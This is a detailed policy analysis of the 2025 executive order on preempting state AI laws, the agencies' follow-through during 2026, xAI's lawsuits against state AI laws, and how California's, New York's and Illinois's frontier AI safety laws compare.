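By late February 2026, Leading the Future's affiliates had spent more than $5.1 million on federal races. One of their targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. AI policy was the reason for the spending, but most of the group's advertisements didn't mention AI, as Sludge (2026) reported. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same tactic in the previous election.

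Meta's committees, by contrast, were trying to influence who wrote state laws, and preemption was not their stated aim. The American Technology Excellence Project promised "tens of millions" for state candidates friendly to AI, and a second committee supported candidates in California who preferred innovation to "stringent regulations". By February, Sludge put the planned spending of the super PACs that Meta funded at $65 million. Influence over state laws would matter much less if Meta expected Washington to override them soon. Meta set up both committees before the order, so they are not a response to it, but the company evidently still thought state politics mattered after the signing.

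About two months after the signing, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group allied with the committees that Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, had set up to oppose Leading the Future. Sludge reported the same figure as the planned spending of the super PACs Anthropic backed. The gift is stronger evidence of Anthropic's attitude to preemption than anything in its lobbying reports, because it funded opponents of a network that was campaigning to override state laws. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic opposed the order, which concerned lawsuits and grants.

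*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that by October 2026 AI industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress, despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both houses the following month. That result is weak evidence of what voters thought about preemption, particularly if the later advertisements avoided AI, as most of the early ones had.

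## Does an order without Congress help AI developers?

Some technology lobbyists complained privately that the order had made a federal law harder to pass, while NetChoice and INCOMPAS publicly praised it. Both camps wanted one national rule but disagreed about whether a president acting alone would bring it closer, the first real split in the industry's response. The frontier developers mostly stayed out of the argument, leaving it to trade groups, lawyers and businesses that use AI. By early December 2026, federal agencies had had almost a year to carry out the order, long enough to check both predictions.

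### The case that it helps

The order could help developers even if the government doesn't win in court. A state that passes an AI law now risks a federal lawsuit and the loss of grants, so a legislature with a marginal bill may narrow it or drop it, leaving developers with less to comply with. Officials can also pressure legislators informally. By April 2026 the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it didn't like, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

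The other argument that the order helps developers is that federal attacks on state laws keep preemption on Congress's agenda, and that the order made the White House write down what it wanted a bill to contain. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz made this argument when he thanked Trump for the order. The two arguments conflict, though, because if the threats did stop states from legislating, the patchwork of state laws would shrink and Congress would have less reason to replace it.

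### The case that it harms

State laws stay enforceable until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) pointed out a week after the signing. A large developer that treated the order as permission to ignore SB 53 would have risked civil penalties from January. Large developers therefore had the same compliance costs as before, and also had to work out which state laws the Justice Department might challenge.

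The seven business leaders who spoke anonymously to Brady made a similar case, though nothing suggests that any of them ran a frontier developer. They thought the order was probably illegal, and all agreed that Trump could not set aside the rights of states by himself. None wanted a patchwork of state laws. One feared "a race to be the Delaware of AI", referring to the state where many American companies incorporate because its laws suit them. But they also didn't want a regulatory vacuum, or rules from the White House instead of Congress. One complained that "it's more expensive to set standards in court". The head of a business technology company preferred less regulation, but still wanted "some regulation" rather than none.

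This is a small sample of seven people whom a journalist chose, and most of them probably buy AI rather than build it. Their views are still relevant because they shared the developers' main complaint about state laws but doubted the order.

The last argument is that the order would harden opposition. By late January 2026, Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had threatened to sue over it. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reported that the suit would be his 51st against the Trump administration.

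### The commerce clause argument

The threat the order poses to states depends partly on its legal theories. New York's RAISE Act is a good test case because it requires disclosures from large developers but doesn't regulate what their models may say.

Andreessen Horowitz promoted the commerce clause argument in September 2025. It starts from the observation that a developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so a New York law also affects business in Texas and California. S&P Global quotes a letter in which Representatives Evans and Langworthy say the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator".

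To argue that the law is invalid, supporters rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court said that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like the RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone much safer, and if the benefit is close to zero, even a moderate burden looks excessive.

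*Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), written the day after the draft order leaked, calls this argument "legally meritless" as applied to the best-known state laws. New York's legislature made a policy judgement, by an overwhelming majority, that the RAISE Act will make people safer. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court said that such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. *Pike* is a poor comparison because it concerned an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there, which protected the growers' interests, and the Court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law.

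The burden is also hard to call excessive, because the large companies that bear the RAISE Act's main duties already publish a similar framework for California. Bullock accepts that other laws could fail, such as one that regulated out-of-state developers but exempted local ones.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The order relies on this limit when it tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures. Challengers of the RAISE Act would argue that New York makes developers publish views on a contested subject. People disagree about how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, and a company that considers the risk negligible must still publish a document about managing it.

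States have long required businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising as long as the requirement was not unduly burdensome. A report of a safety incident is factual, and it goes to a state office instead of the public. A statement of the tests a company runs before releasing a model is also factual.

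A requirement to assess how dangerous a model might be is more vulnerable to challenge, because the assessment is partly opinion. A safety framework is also not an advertisement, so a court might decline to apply *Zauderer* to it. Of the order's theories, the First Amendment one is probably the most serious threat to a disclosure law, although a judge who accepted it might strike down only some of the law's requirements.

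### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deceptive outputs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its theory in July 2026 as a proposed policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. AI companies lead users to expect output that faithfully serves the users' own objectives.
2. A company that steers its output towards a different objective without telling users may therefore deceive them, which section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits.
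3. Wanting to comply with a state law is no defence to deception.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, so federal law impliedly preempts it.

The theory covers deliberate steering. A model's ordinary mistakes, known as hallucinations, don't count as deception on their own, but a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen.

The second step excludes the RAISE Act, because a developer can publish a framework and report an incident without changing any of its model's answers. Arnold & Porter similarly says that developers can arguably comply with transparency laws in general and still tell users the truth.

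Even against Colorado, the theory has a gap at the fourth step. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its system aims to do, so a company could adjust its outputs for Colorado, disclose the change and obey both laws. The FTC could reply that a law which pushes companies towards hidden steering obstructs the purpose of the federal ban, even if companies can comply with both. A court would have to accept a very broad idea of deception to agree.

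This theory could also hurt developers. NetChoice (2026) warned that the draft would expose companies to federal scrutiny for routine safety work, since a model that refuses a dangerous request is also following a design choice that its user didn't ask for. It asked for exemptions for good-faith safety measures and for compliance with state law. Without the second exemption, it said, a company could face federal scrutiny for following a state's law and state penalties for breaking it.

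### Conditions on federal grants

A federal agency generally can't add conditions to grants without authorisation from Congress. New York could therefore argue that the Commerce Department can't withhold the state's BEAD money over the RAISE Act.

A recent case supports that argument. The Department of Transportation had tried to make states help enforce federal immigration law as a condition of its grants. According to Bullock, a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the conditions exceeded the department's authority under the grant statutes, were "arbitrary and capricious" (the legal term for agency decisions without adequate reasons), and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause. New York could make all three arguments about BEAD.

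Bullock calls all three at least somewhat plausible but doesn't predict who would win, partly because a higher court could overturn the Rhode Island ruling. The order's review of other discretionary grants is even harder to assess. The federal government gives states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants under many different statutes. A condition about AI would be more reasonable for some of those grants than for others.

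### What the agencies had done by December 2026

The Justice Department had created the AI Litigation Task Force by 9 January 2026, a day before its deadline, according to a news report cited in Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The agencies missed all three deadlines that fell on 11 March.

| Step | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | In place by 9 January |
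| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 24 April, with no later sign of it |
| Notice on BEAD eligibility | 11 March 2026 | Delayed; partial guidance on other uses in September |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; no sign of a final version |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the list | No deadline until the list appears |
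| Recommendation to Congress | None | Released in March |

The lack of a Commerce Department list of conflicting state laws delayed much of the rest of the order. On 24 April Axios reported that the department had neither completed nor announced the list. The department may have published it later, but in July NetChoice asked the government to identify conflicting state laws through "public lists", which suggests it had not. Without a list, no state has officially lost eligibility for BEAD money because of an AI law.

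On 6 March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency wanted more time to review comments and hear from state officials. At the end of June about $20 billion was still on hold, and the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

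On 3 September the administration said states could use part of the money for another round of building projects (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). It is unclear whether that notice mentioned AI laws. The next day the agency said more guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month, when *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) described senators pressing the agency for answers. The delay affected states with and without AI laws, so it was a poor way to punish the states that had passed them.

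California's case shows how the administration might use broadband money to put pressure on states. In November the state accepted its BEAD money but disputed the federal conditions, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. It wanted to keep enforcing its net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all traffic equally, and its rules requiring certain phone companies to serve everyone in their area. Advocacy groups had urged California to refuse the $1.4 billion for fear of losing state regulations, and the state's objections did not sway the federal agency, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. The administration was therefore willing to use broadband money against state rules, but the reported dispute was over telecommunications rules, not AI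 laws such as SB 53.

The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed statement, nearly four months after the deadline. The agency said in its announcement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed that act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In the proposed statement, the FTC also criticises the law that replaced it because it might make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

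The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did less. Early in 2026 its chairman, Brendan Carr, told Congress that it would open the proceeding the order asked for and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. It is unclear whether the FCC had opened it by December. The FCC had also asked whether to look at state AI laws as part of an inquiry into rules that slow the building of wired networks. The order did not create that inquiry, which concerns the FCC's existing power to override state policies that effectively prevent telecommunications construction. The RAISE Act does not prevent such construction. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to stretch the Communications Act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

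The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April and, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law in August. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to sue a state over an AI law or withhold money, although the Justice Department had already joined the Colorado suit by then. The government therefore did more to act on its threat to sue than on its threat to withhold money, though xAI had started both suits.

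### Comments from the industry and the states

Brief searches found no comment on the FTC's proposal from a frontier developer in its own name. They didn't cover the full docket, so OpenAI or Google may have filed one. NetChoice, which describes xAI as a member, did comment, but it notes that its views aren't necessarily those of every member.

NetChoice, one of the order's warmest supporters, applauded it on the day Trump signed it. In July the group still supported the goal, but it told the FTC that "non-binding guidance cannot substitute for true legal preemption". A company that relied on the statement in a state court would have no workable defence. NetChoice noted that even the Justice Department had avoided preemption arguments in the Colorado case and used constitutional ones. It wanted the FTC to report to Congress on conflicting state laws and recommend a statute that expressly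 overrides them. OpenAI made a similar point in its footnote.

Other commenters objected to the FTC judging accuracy at all, some on the free-speech grounds that the order had used against state laws. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories asked the agency to withdraw the proposal, which was one of the order's measures. They argued that it violated the First Amendment and could not preempt state laws that Congress had left in place. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but urged it to be restrained about its own authority.

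In the FCC's inquiry, INCOMPAS and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported examining state AI laws. INCOMPAS targeted only state limits on using AI for tasks such as managing networks and preventing fraud, and it said the proposal "does not regulate AI models writ large". If INCOMPAS had succeeded, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been unaffected.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, opposed preemption by the FCC. In a filing on the California Attorney General's website, they argued that the FCC lacked the authority to preempt state laws and had not given proper notice of which laws it might preempt. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general later commented on the FTC's proposal, but Tennessee and Utah did not join them.

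### State lawmaking after the order

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global, which cites the tracking firm MultiState.ai. Almost all of them must predate the order. Brief searches found no comparable count for 2026, so it's unclear whether the number of new laws rose or fell.

By mid-June, state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. The bills were often narrower than earlier ones, a change the Associated Press linked to broader bills that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed. Those defeats would have given legislators a reason to write narrower bills even without Trump's order, so the change may not be a sign that the order deterred them.

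Illinois went further than California or New York. Its legislature almost unanimously passed a bill requiring frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

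Colorado, by contrast, replaced its AI Act with a lighter law. It is doubtful that the order deserves credit for this, because Governor Polis already wanted to get rid of the act before Trump signed the order. According to Bullock, Polis had even backed broad federal preemption to do so. Supporters of the order could still claim the change as a success, since the act was the only law the order singled out.

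### Which prediction held

Developers still had to obey state laws, as predicted. SB 53 took effect on schedule, New York's law was weeks from taking effect in December 2026, and Illinois had added an audit requirement that neither of those laws has. The largest developers had more state duties to plan for than when the order was signed.

The prediction about deterrence is harder to judge, because the agencies never carried out most of the threat. A count of new laws also wouldn't include any bill that a Republican legislator dropped after a call from the White House. Those calls are the best evidence that the pressure worked, and they fit the expectation that it would affect smaller conservative states most. But the laws that cost frontier developers most come from California, New York and Illinois, where the threat made little visible difference.

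Events in Congress don't clearly support either side. In March the White House sent its recommendation, a four-page document that Axios described as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft suggests the order hadn't made compromise impossible, as some lobbyists had feared it would. Key members of both parties attacked a bipartisan House draft that month, and no preemption law had passed by early December. The order doesn't account for all of that resistance, since Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws before Trump signed it.

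## Lawsuits by AI companies against state laws

xAI sued three states within eight months of the signing of the December 2025 executive order. A developer that thinks a state AI law is unconstitutional can ask a federal court to block it without waiting for Congress or the Justice Department to act. Suing a state is expensive and loses the company goodwill, so a lawsuit is stronger evidence of its position than a complaint about the patchwork of state laws.

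| State law | What it requires | xAI sued | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Public summaries of the data used to train generative AI | 29 December 2025 | In force; judges heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, plus disclosures | 9 April 2026 | Replaced by a lighter law; case paused |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | No AI "nudification" technology | 27 July 2026 | In force; xAI gave notice of appeal in September |

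None of these suits challenges SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Elon Musk's companies were suing states before the order. In September 2024 his social media company, X Corp., won an appeal over reporting requirements in California's AB 587, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief supporting X Corp. In August 2025 X Corp. won a permanent injunction against another California law, on what content platforms may carry, according to its lawyers at Cahill (2026).

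The laws' effective dates explain the timing of xAI's lawsuits at least as well as the executive order does. xAI sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect, and Minnesota five days before that state's ban took effect.

### California: summaries of training data

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers of these systems must post high-level summaries of the training datasets on their websites, and the summaries must cover 12 listed categories of information.

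xAI called this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It made three constitutional claims. Under the First Amendment, it argued that California was forcing it to speak. It also argued that the law took its valuable data without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids, and that the law was too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement while the case continues, and warned that enforcement would "gut the AI industry" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026)).

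The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain. A list of every source would help a rival, but a general description might not. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026. He criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires that success be likely, not just possible. A spokesperson for the state's justice department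 celebrated a "key win" (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)), although Bernal did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California answered that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It had outside support. A safety advocacy group and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief for the state, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). So did the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, which argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large developers act as gatekeepers of information about how their systems work. By 28 November the court had not published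 a decision.

The appeal matters for SB 53 because that law also compels disclosure, and a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind California's federal trial courts. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit sided with X Corp. and blocked a reporting requirement on First Amendment grounds.

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described the department's Colorado intervention in late April as its first in a case against a state AI law, so the department had not intervened in the California case for at least the first three months of that case. It is unclear whether the department filed anything in the appeal.

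### Colorado: what xAI argued

In its Colorado suit, xAI challenged the only state law the order singles out. The law carried penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six constitutional claims, the most developed of which is about free speech.

xAI argues that its choices in building its Grok model are a form of expression, like the design of a video game. It wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". To prevent algorithmic discrimination, it says, it would have to change the training data, the fine-tuning or the limits on Grok's answers. It also objects that the act exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which in its view shows Colorado favouring one side of a political argument.

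The claim that compliance would mean rebuilding Grok is the weakest part of xAI's argument. By xAI's own account, the duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI's consumer terms already forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing, but its business terms do not expressly do so. xAI could arguably have reduced its exposure by changing its business terms, although it might have lost customers in finance and health care.

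In a second free-speech claim, xAI challenges the act's disclosure duties. Its remaining claims are that the act regulated conduct outside Colorado (xAI has no offices in the state), that terms such as "high-risk" were too vague, and that the diversity exemption denied people equal protection of the laws.

xAI cited the order in two parts of the complaint. It quoted the order's criticism of Colorado and its complaint about 50 regulatory regimes, and mentioned the AI Litigation Task Force. But it didn't claim that the order overrides Colorado's law, and none of the six claims relies on preemption. It used the order as evidence of federal policy, in one passage directly after a list of think-tank opinions about American leadership in AI.

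xAI cited the order in its own lawsuit against a state, which goes further than a general call for a national standard. The lawsuit is weaker evidence of how xAI reacted in December, because the company filed the complaint four months after the signing and lawyers will cite almost any government document that helps their client.

### The Justice Department joins, and Colorado rewrites the law

On 24 April the Justice Department asked to intervene (join the case as a party), and the judge agreed the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important to the public.

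The department's case was narrower than xAI's because the department made only equal protection arguments. It argued that the act pushed companies to discriminate by making them correct statistical disparities between groups, and that the act's diversity exemption permitted deliberate discrimination. The Justice Department's (2026) announcement mentioned neither the order nor the Task Force, though one official's warning about "false results" and "ideological bias" closely followed the order's wording. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the intervention "could well be a product" of the order. It is unclear whether the department cited the order in its court filing.

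Colorado had not responded to xAI's claims when the department joined, according to the Miami Herald, and the docket lists no answer since. Instead, the parties asked the court to pause the case. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred Attorney General Philip Weiser from enforcing the act or any replacement passed in that legislative session. The bar lasts until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction request that xAI had yet to file. Weiser also can't later pursue violations committed during the pause.

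Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, overstated the result by crediting the Task Force with winning "its first legal challenge" and writing that the court had "fully blocked enforcement". Colorado consented to the pause, and the judge did not assess whether the act was constitutional. Weiser also had little reason to fight for the act, which he had called "really problematic" in August 2025. According to Proskauer, he did not intend to write rules under it while legislators were trying to amend it.

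Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Governor Polis signed it within two weeks. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), which was the main target of xAI's suit.

The proposal to drop that duty predates xAI's lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have hurried legislators. According to xAI's own complaint, a working group convened by Polis published a draft without the duty on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. No legislator had introduced the draft by 9 April, and the session was due to end in mid-May. With a lawsuit pending and the federal government opposing the state, another failed rewrite would have been harder to defend.

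Apart from a lawyer's withdrawal in October, the docket shows no activity between the pause and mid-November. xAI must request its injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the new law, which are due by 1 January 2027. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* says that xAI and the Justice Department are expected to challenge the new law too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. Even if the law takes effect on time, the pause will prevent Weiser from enforcing it at first.

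### Minnesota: a ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's law bans technology that adds realistic intimate body parts to an image that did not show them, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) describes the ban as the first of its kind in the country. xAI argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression. The state replied that the law is constitutional and that xAI had no standing to sue.

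xAI lost two requests to block the law, mainly because it had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. When the court refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September, it also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. It did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI gave notice of appeal the same day.

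The Justice Department had filed in support of xAI before that ruling (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It is not established whether the department relied on the executive order. Its support could not make up for xAI's delay.

### Whether the other developers went to court

The docket in the Colorado case through 16 November lists no motion or supporting brief from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or any trade group.

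Beyond that case, it is unclear whether any of the six filed a brief in California or Minnesota, brought its own suit against a state AI law after the order, or supported one through a trade group. Finding out would take a search of court dockets across the country.

Trade groups can help with these lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported X Corp.'s challenge to California's AB 587, and xAI's free-speech argument in Colorado relies partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media that the trade group NetChoice litigated. The AB 587 case and *Moody* both predate the order, so neither is evidence that a trade group acted on it.

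### Reasons a developer might not sue

In Colorado, other developers had an obvious reason to leave the lawsuit to xAI. The judge's order does not limit the pause to xAI, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as covering only that company. As worded, the order gave Google and Microsoft the same protection without their having to sue. The new law also removed every developer's duty to prevent discrimination.

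xAI's rivals would gain less by waiting for the outcome of its California lawsuit. xAI is asking the Ninth Circuit to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against xAI itself. If it wins, its rivals will have a helpful precedent, but they may still need to sue to get the same protection.

Ease of compliance better explains why Anthropic and OpenAI have not challenged SB 53. Anthropic says it already did what the law requires, and OpenAI said it could "live with it", so neither would gain much by suing. The same reasoning could apply to AB 2013 if a short, general summary is enough to comply. A developer that sued might also have to tell the court about the datasets it hopes to keep private, because Bernal wanted specifics.

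Relations with state governments probably also affect whether companies sue, especially in OpenAI's case. OpenAI praised the combination of New York's and California's laws in the same month that xAI sued California, and a lawsuit would have undone some of the goodwill from that praise. But being based in California doesn't by itself prevent a company from suing the state, since xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto.

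Weak legal claims are a less convincing reason for other companies not to sue. xAI has yet to win a contested ruling in any of the three cases, which might discourage them, but it lost in Minnesota mainly because it was late, and Bernal took its California claims seriously. A rival's lawyers would have grounds to think a better-prepared challenge to a disclosure law could succeed.

xAI also made its Colorado suit an awkward one for rivals to support. To show that building a model is an act of expression, it contrasted Grok with competing models that it described as politically biased. It criticised Google's Gemini for depicting the Founding Fathers and German soldiers of the 1940s in a variety of ethnicities. It even claimed that rival models showed "eco-bias" by advising a driver to walk to a petrol station 100 feet away to buy petrol for the car, when a simple reasoning error is the likelier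 explanation. Google or Anthropic could have opposed Colorado's law without endorsing any of this, but it would have needed to file separately and explain where it disagreed with xAI.

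## Should state safety laws stand until Congress acts?

xAI did not sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Companies have argued about those laws outside court, and mostly about timing. Most of those that have spoken want Congress to set one national rule eventually, but they disagree about what states should be free to do until then. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a third state safety law, in Illinois, seven months after the order. TechNet, which had praised the order, objected to the most important new requirement in that law.

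### New York's rewritten law

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, but only after changing it heavily. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's weaker law, and that legislators then negotiated some of their provisions back in.

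The final law drops the bill's ban on releasing especially dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature approved in June 2025. An audit requirement was also dropped during months of negotiation, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Legislators kept a dedicated enforcement office and a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents.

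OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, telling The New York Times that having similar laws in two large state economies was good for policy overall, IAPP reported. In the same statement, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked for federal legislation, treating the state laws as second best to a national standard. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, treated them as the start of one, saying they "should inspire Congress to build on them". By June 2026, OpenAI had adopted Heck's position.

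Both companies were responding to the rewritten law, so neither statement is evidence that they would have accepted the original bill. OpenAI welcomed the law, but its president reportedly funded Leading the Future (LTF), a super PAC that targeted Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it "does not direct the activities of LTF", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

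Tech:NYC (2025), a New York trade group, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action. The group thus gave a state law moderate approval for reducing the same patchwork that the White House had cited as a reason to remove state laws.

### How matching laws can work as a national standard

A developer can want Congress to override state laws and still support a particular state law, because the objection to a patchwork is that the laws differ. Most of the cost of complying with SB 53 probably comes from writing a safety framework, assessing models against it and setting up a way to catch and report incidents. A company that has done this for California can reuse most of the work in New York, whose law adds some filings, a fee and a shorter deadline. If the laws differ only in how strict they are, a company can comply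 with all of them by following the strictest one everywhere.

Lehane wrote in July 2026 that states could create a national standard in practice by passing laws that "mirror one another." He said the laws should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. In his account, California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that a second state could adopt them, and Illinois added a way to verify what companies disclose.

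When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that New York and California were setting de facto national rules. After Illinois joined them, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) said the three states had created "essentially a national framework". They have only about 20% of the country's population, but legislators estimate that they make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). A frontier developer is unlikely to give up that much of its home market to avoid publishing a safety framework.

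The arrangement is fragile, though. If any state adds a duty, a company that follows the strictest law everywhere has to meet it nationwide. Even identically worded laws could differ in practice, because each state's attorney general enforces that state's law and could interpret a term like "catastrophic risk" differently. This approach also doesn't help with other kinds of state AI law, such as rules on hiring or training data, unless states converge on a common model for those too.

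This strategy also gives OpenAI a reason to be wary of the order. If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down SB 53, other states would lose the model they had been copying. Legislators might give up, but they might instead write laws that differed more from state to state.

### Compliance with SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by December 2026. Anthropic published its safety framework before the law required one. It is unclear how well the other frontier developers have complied.

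Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a company's engineers do what its published framework describes. SB 53 requires the company to publish the framework but doesn't require anyone independent to check that the engineers follow it.

Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for breaking the rules. This makes OpenAI sound more cooperative on SB 53 than it was, given its letter asking Governor Newsom for other ways to comply.

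### Illinois adds an annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its definitions, duties and enforcement closely resemble those in the other two laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explained. Its main addition is the annual audit.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
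|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, stronger than California's |

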